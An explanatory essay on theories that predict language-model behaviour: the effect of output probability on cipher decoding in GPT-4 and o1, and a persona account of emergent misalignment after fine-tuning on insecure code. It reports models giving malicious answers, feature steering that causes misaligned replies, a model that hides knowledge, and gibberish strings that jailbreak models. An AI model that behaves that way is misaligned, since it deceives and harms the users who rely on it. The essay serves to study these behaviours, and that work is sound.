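For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every message except the right one, in which case the second factor makes no difference. But a network's estimates are never perfect, so some wrong messages keep a little probability, and common phrases then have an advantage. Suppose a coded sentence contains the word "chanted", and the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" over "changed" by 9 to 1. If "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the probability of the correct word is only

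$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100} \approx 8\%.$$

GPT-4 made this very mistake. When the correct sentence was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed".

McCoy and colleagues made two more predictions from the same analysis. A model should do worse on rarer tasks, because it has had less practice with them. It should sometimes also do worse on unusual inputs, but this effect should be weaker. They tested the predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then on three more models in McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The results for GPT-4 include some very large differences:

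| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Moving misplaced articles | Answer is a likely sentence | 83% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 2% |
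| Translating into Pig Latin | Common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version of the rules | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Input is a likely sentence | 21% | Input is an unlikely string of words | 11% |

Task frequency mattered just as clearly across all 25 possible shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, the last because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on these three and less than 3% of the time on every other shift. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be" in place of a sentence about a professor. We would expect this from a predictor that has extracted almost nothing from the coded letters and produces likely English instead.

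The prediction that input probability would have a weak effect also held on most tasks. The main exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, where models were much less accurate for less probable names. McCoy and colleagues had expected an exception of this kind, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

Of the three, this is the best example of a prediction made before the evidence for it. McCoy and colleagues chose unusual tasks because their analysis implied that models would fail on them, and some of the failures would have been hard to guess from the models' other abilities. However, they predicted only which of two conditions would be harder and could not calculate by how much. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places their work at the computational level, meaning that it analyses the problem a system has to solve without specifying how the system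 solves it.

Next-token prediction may not be the cause either. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system modelling the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it has practised. All five models had also been through post-training, which the researchers left out of their analysis. They reasoned that pre-training probably shapes a model more because it takes up most of the training.

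### Does the effect survive training to reason?

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a good test of that assumption because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that this training might remove the effect, but that the effect might also remain because o1 had presumably learned to predict text as well. The original account could not predict which would happen without further assumptions about post-training.

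In the experiment, o1 did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Task frequency had almost no effect on o1's scores on the original tests, partly because many of them were close to 100%. The effect returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. o1 was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer task, as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

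Later evidence is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating better task instructions, and finds that the instructions improve accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones. The instructions also helped some of the weaker reasoning models of early 2025, including o3-mini on its low setting, so those models had not fully mastered the cipher. These results don't show how large the effect is in the strongest models of 2026. Models now also commonly have tools, and one that writes a short program to decode the message should do equally well on every shift. McCoy and colleagues suggested running code to avoid the problem. Testing for the effect in a current model will require harder tasks, or counting reasoning tokens as well as errors.

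### The assistant as a character

A different account starts from the people who write text or appear in it. To continue a story or a forum discussion well, a base model has to predict what a particular person would say or do next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model as something like an author who can write many characters, or personas. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. They work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to several writers from 2022 onwards.

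The account gives a rule for predicting the effects of post-training. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would respond to this prompt in this way, and we expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response, the rule in its simplest form is

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

Like the reward-tilted formula, this treats post-training as an update to the base model's probabilities, but here the update concerns who is speaking.

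Suppose a user asks for some ordinary code and the training example answers with code that contains a hidden security hole. Assume that a helpful expert would write this 1% of the time, and that a careless or a malicious programmer would write it half the time. The probabilities of the three characters then change as follows:

| Character | At the start | After one such example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
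| Helpful expert | 98% | 49% | 2% |
| Careless programmer | 1% | 25% | 49% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 25% | 49% |

A malicious programmer may also give dangerous medical advice or say they want to harm people. Training on bad code could therefore make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

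The discovery came before Marks and colleagues published their account, and they present it as a surprising result that the account explains. The idea that models simulate characters already existed, and someone could have used it to predict the result, but that earns the idea less credit than an actual prediction would.

A better test is whether the account predicts when the misalignment will disappear. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful expert is about as likely to write it as anyone else, so the response is not evidence about the character, and the helpful expert in the table would stay at 98%. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code, but with prompts that ask for it to be insecure, do not become broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the account, because an explanation based only on the content of the code would predict no difference.

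### Tests inside the network

The persona account also implies that fine-tuning should use characters the base model already represents. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and found several features related to misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active in pre-training documents that quote morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on just a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again, which is easier to explain if the helpful character was still available.

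Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and intervening in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

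These experiments link a behaviour after fine-tuning to particular structure from pre-training, the kind of link a general explanation would need. But they don't show that the network represents a character. A feature that is active on villains' speech could represent a type of person or just hostile language, and strengthening it might produce hostile answers in both cases. To tell the two apart, we would have to check whether strengthening the feature also produces traits of villains that don't sound hostile, such as patient deception.

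The account is even less help in predicting how misaligned a model will be on a given question. The figures in the table of characters are invented, and a real forecast would need measurements of the starting probabilities and of each character's habits.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. It also reports that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, some of the information needed to forecast the misalignment is already in the network before that fine-tuning begins.

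### Is there anything besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In a shorter statement, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they fully explain that behaviour or will continue to do so.

One rival view, which its supporters illustrate with a monster wearing a mask, holds that the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. The opposite view holds that the network is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them, or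 it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system as a whole would still be deceptive. The two models would give the same answers about the Olympics but might behave differently elsewhere.

Some of Anthropic's own observations don't fit a model that only predicts text. Researchers wrote the start of a user's message, in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one, and had the model continue it. Claude wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the text of the user's message.

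Other apparent counterexamples are easier to explain away. Researchers can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, though no ordinary character would find such strings persuasive. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network, so that it simulates the Assistant badly. This is plausible, but the account becomes very hard to refute if we can attribute any unexpected behaviour to bad simulation.

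The persona account suggests that a model that refuses to break into a neighbour's email will also refuse to help read a partner's private messages, because the same sort of person would refuse both. This helps predict responses to requests that never appeared in training, but it is much less useful for a garbled request or an optimised string, where the result depends on how the network recognises harm. Post-training can also add features related to refusal, so the base model's characters may not fully predict when the model will refuse.

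### Could heavy reinforcement learning outgrow these accounts?

All three accounts assume that pre-training has lasting effects. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. Such a network pursues a goal that it can't have taken from a character in a text. They expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunities to develop abilities and goals in this way.

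A small experiment shows how far post-training can improve on pre-training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers had to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. When the training text contained few long worked solutions, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on new strings. Adding reinforcement learning made them succeed, and their responses became longer. An account of the models' average performance after pre-training would not have predicted this, but one that included the rare long solutions might have.

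Other results suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a model's output close to what was probable under the base model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well base models predicted the reasoning that models wrote before and after further training. The reasoning stayed about as predictable after reinforcement learning but became markedly less predictable after fine-tuning on examples.

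Even when we know that a behaviour comes from earlier training, it can be hard to predict how later training will change it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces models' use of the hesitation word "wait" to the data used in training before reinforcement learning. In Phi-4, reinforcement learning raised the word's frequency from 1.56 to 2.58 per 1,000 tokens. In another run, a fine-tuned model started at 7.52 per 1,000 tokens, but after 400 steps of reinforcement learning it did not use the word once in about three million tokens.

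The objection affects the three accounts differently. Reinforcement learning can break the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The hallucination bound then no longer applies, and any remaining errors need an explanation based on the rewards. The effect of an answer's probability was weaker in o1 but did not disappear. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models, so the persona account is not limited to fine-tuning on examples. Marks and colleagues report an intuition, which they have not measured, that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.
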